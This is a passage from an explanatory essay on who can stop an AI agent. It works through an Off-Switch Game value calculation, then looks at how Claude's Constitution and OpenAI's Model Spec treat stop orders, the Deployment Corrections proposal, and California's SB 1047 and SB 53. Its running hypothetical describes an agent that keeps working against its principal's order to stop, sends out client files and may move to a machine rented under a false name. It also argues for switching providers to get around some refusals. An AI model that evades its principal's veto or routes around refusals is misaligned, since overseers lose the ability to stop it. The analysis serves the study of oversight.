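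The consultancy would gain more if the agent itself ran on a hosted model. Revoking the key would then stop both the agent's planning and its helpers, provided the agent and helpers used the same account and the agent's program had no backup model.

### What a veto is worth

A simple calculation, adapted from the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), shows how much is lost when the person who holds the switch doesn't know what the principal wants. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

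If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot loses nothing by waiting for the human's decision. If it is switched off, the robot can infer that its action would have been a mistake. The robot keeps the off switch working because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

Suppose an action by the research agent is worth +10 to the consultancy with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a stopped action is worth 0. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are illustrative. If nobody checks the agent, the expected value is:

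0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If a fully informed principal stops every bad action and no good ones, it is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now let a provider hold the switch instead. If it stops a share *b* of the bad actions and a share *g* of the good ones, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − g) − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − b) = 2 + 4b − 6g

A discerning provider might stop half of the bad actions, because many of them also break its rules, and 5% of the good ones. An indiscriminate provider might stop 10% of each.

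| Who can stop the action | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Expected value | Chance that a stopped action was bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 2 | – |
| Fully informed principal | 100% | 0% | 6 | 100% |
| Discerning provider | 50% | 5% | 3.7 | 87% |
| Indiscriminate provider | 10% | 10% | 1.8 | 40% |

The principal's veto adds 4 to the value of leaving the agent unchecked. The discerning provider adds only 1.7, and the indiscriminate provider lowers the value slightly. In this example, a provider does more good than harm only if *b* is more than 1.5 times *g*.

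When a principal has changed its mind about a lawful task, the provider cannot tell the unwanted requests from the wanted ones, so if it stops any, it will stop the same share of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch that ignores the value of the action to a lightning strike. Their robot would never prefer waiting for such a switch over deciding for itself whether acting or switching off is better.

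How a loyal agent should respond to a refusal depends on which provider refused, as the last column of the table shows. If the discerning provider refuses, the action was probably bad, and carrying it out through another provider would be worth about −7.4 on average, so the agent should accept the refusal. If the indiscriminate provider refuses, the action is no more likely to be bad than before, and going elsewhere is still worth +2. Automatic switching between providers is therefore reasonable when refusals come from outages and crude filters, but dangerous when some come from a provider that is better than the agent at recognizing bad actions.

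The provider's switch is more useful as a second switch. Suppose the consultancy watches its agent half the time and stops nothing when it isn't watching. The consultancy's veto alone is then worth 4 on average. Adding the discerning provider raises this to 4.7, because the provider catches half of the bad actions the consultancy misses. But if the consultancy watched all the time, the same provider would lower the value from 6 to 5.7, because the only actions left for it to stop would be good ones.

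The calculation assumes a fully informed principal, which is generous. The consultancy in the earlier example took 51 hours to notice that its agent was sending out client files. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who choose badly, and note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A careless principal might do worse than a discerning provider. The calculation also counts only value to the principal, so it leaves out the harm that a provider prevents when it stops a criminal's agent.

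### Whose order the recruited model follows

The consultancy could also try telling the recruited model to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow, but these rules are little help to a principal outside the conversation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of party, called principals: Anthropic, the operators who use Claude through the API, and the users who talk to it. A party's role in the conversation determines whether Claude treats it as an operator or a user, so an AI system can be either. When one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, it is their operator, their user or both.

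The research agent presumably has the same standing when it calls Claude, because it writes the instructions and the requests. From Claude's side the agent is the principal, so Claude should normally stop if the agent tells it to. The consultancy may own the account, but Claude receives its messages only if the agent's program passes them on. A perfectly obedient Claude would therefore keep helping an agent that was disobeying its own principal, because Claude would have no way to detect the disobedience.

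Suppose the agent happened to include the manager's order to stop in a folder of documents for Claude to summarise. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should treat instructions inside documents as information, not as commands it must obey. The order could still matter, because they also ask Claude not to undermine the ability of people with proper authority to check an AI system, such as by stopping an action. Claude might reasonably refuse to continue or ask the agent about the order. But the agent chooses which documents to send. The consultancy could have its gateway add the order to every request, but the same gateway could simply refuse the requests.

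Claude can accept a stop order from an unverified source more readily than an order to do something risky. Askell and colleagues say that it can be less wary of a message that claims to come from the operator if the message asks for more caution. They single out stop orders from Anthropic. If a request to pause or to stop an action really comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. They reason that stopping is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop Claude is an important safety mechanism. Claude should be suspicious of an agent that merely claims to speak for Anthropic.

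These are Anthropic's intentions, and *Claude's Constitution* (web edition) acknowledges that training may not fully achieve them. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its models should use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new edition also adds a principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

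OpenAI uses a chain of command to resolve conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that each has a level of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

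The research agent's program writes both the developer and user messages to GPT-6 Astra, so Astra would probably give the agent the authority of both. The principle about stopping may not help the consultancy, because Astra never sees the manager's order, and the request to check some battery statistics is harmless in itself. In an October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey developers and users except in specific categories of request, such as requests that could cause harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Astra would therefore most likely run the check.

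A recruited model can thus be corrigible towards its developer and the agent that calls it, even if the principal has no way to control it. The rules help more when the recruiting agent runs on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because the principal can then instruct that model directly.

### Proposals to make shutdown a duty

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the best-developed proposal for what providers should be able to do. A deployment correction is a restriction a developer places on a model after release. The paper lists five kinds: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and full shutdown. Some of the narrower options suit agents well. For example, a developer could stop a model from using other software or setting itself new sub-goals, while still letting it answer questions.

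Preparation is the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each restriction and who has the authority to order it. They also want developers to monitor their models continuously and to write the right to restrict them into customers' contracts, so that nobody can claim to be surprised. They say some restrictions should trigger automatically, in case an incident escalates before people can meet to discuss it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper that draws on their work, also recommends predefined thresholds and continuous logging.

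They work through two invented incidents. In one, a company raises its limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some then run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back the limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to break through a hosted model's filters. The company considers keeping the hosted model for trusted customers, but withdraws it from everyone because the attackers could take over the trusted accounts. Later thefts of API keys suggest that this was a realistic worry in 2023.

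The proposal is designed for dangerous models and serious misuse, so a principal's wish to stop a harmless survey would not trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to define fallbacks for customers who lose a model, such as a less capable model or a human operator. A hospital needs such a fallback, but an agent that should have stopped could use the less capable model to continue. A provider could avoid this by recording the reason for each refusal and offering no fallback when the account's owner has ordered the stop.

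They also acknowledge that shutdown can be expensive for the company that does it, because customers whose products break may move to a competitor and a cautious company may fall behind less cautious ones. They think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to offset this. The restrictions are also largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

In 2024 California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down large AI models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use that ability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.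 Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a way to shut down what the customer was running.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a required kill switch would discourage developers from sharing their models openly. The final bill partly addressed this objection by covering only copies the developer controlled, so it would not have required anyone to be able to stop downloaded copies.

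Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His argument concerned which models the law should cover and left open whether a shutdown duty was a good idea.

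A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to serious safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

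SB 1047 would have been little use to the consultancy even if Newsom had signed it. The bill required developers to be able to withdraw a model, which Anthropic and OpenAI can already do, and it gave customers no right to have a single agent cut off.

A law could create that right by requiring providers to refuse an agent's requests when its principal asks. It would be hard to prove who the principal is. If the agent runs on the consultancy's server, the consultancy can easily prove that it controls the server, but it can also unplug the server without the provider's help. The right would be most valuable when the agent has moved to a machine rented in a false name and pays for its own account, but then the consultancy would have almost no evidence to show the provider.
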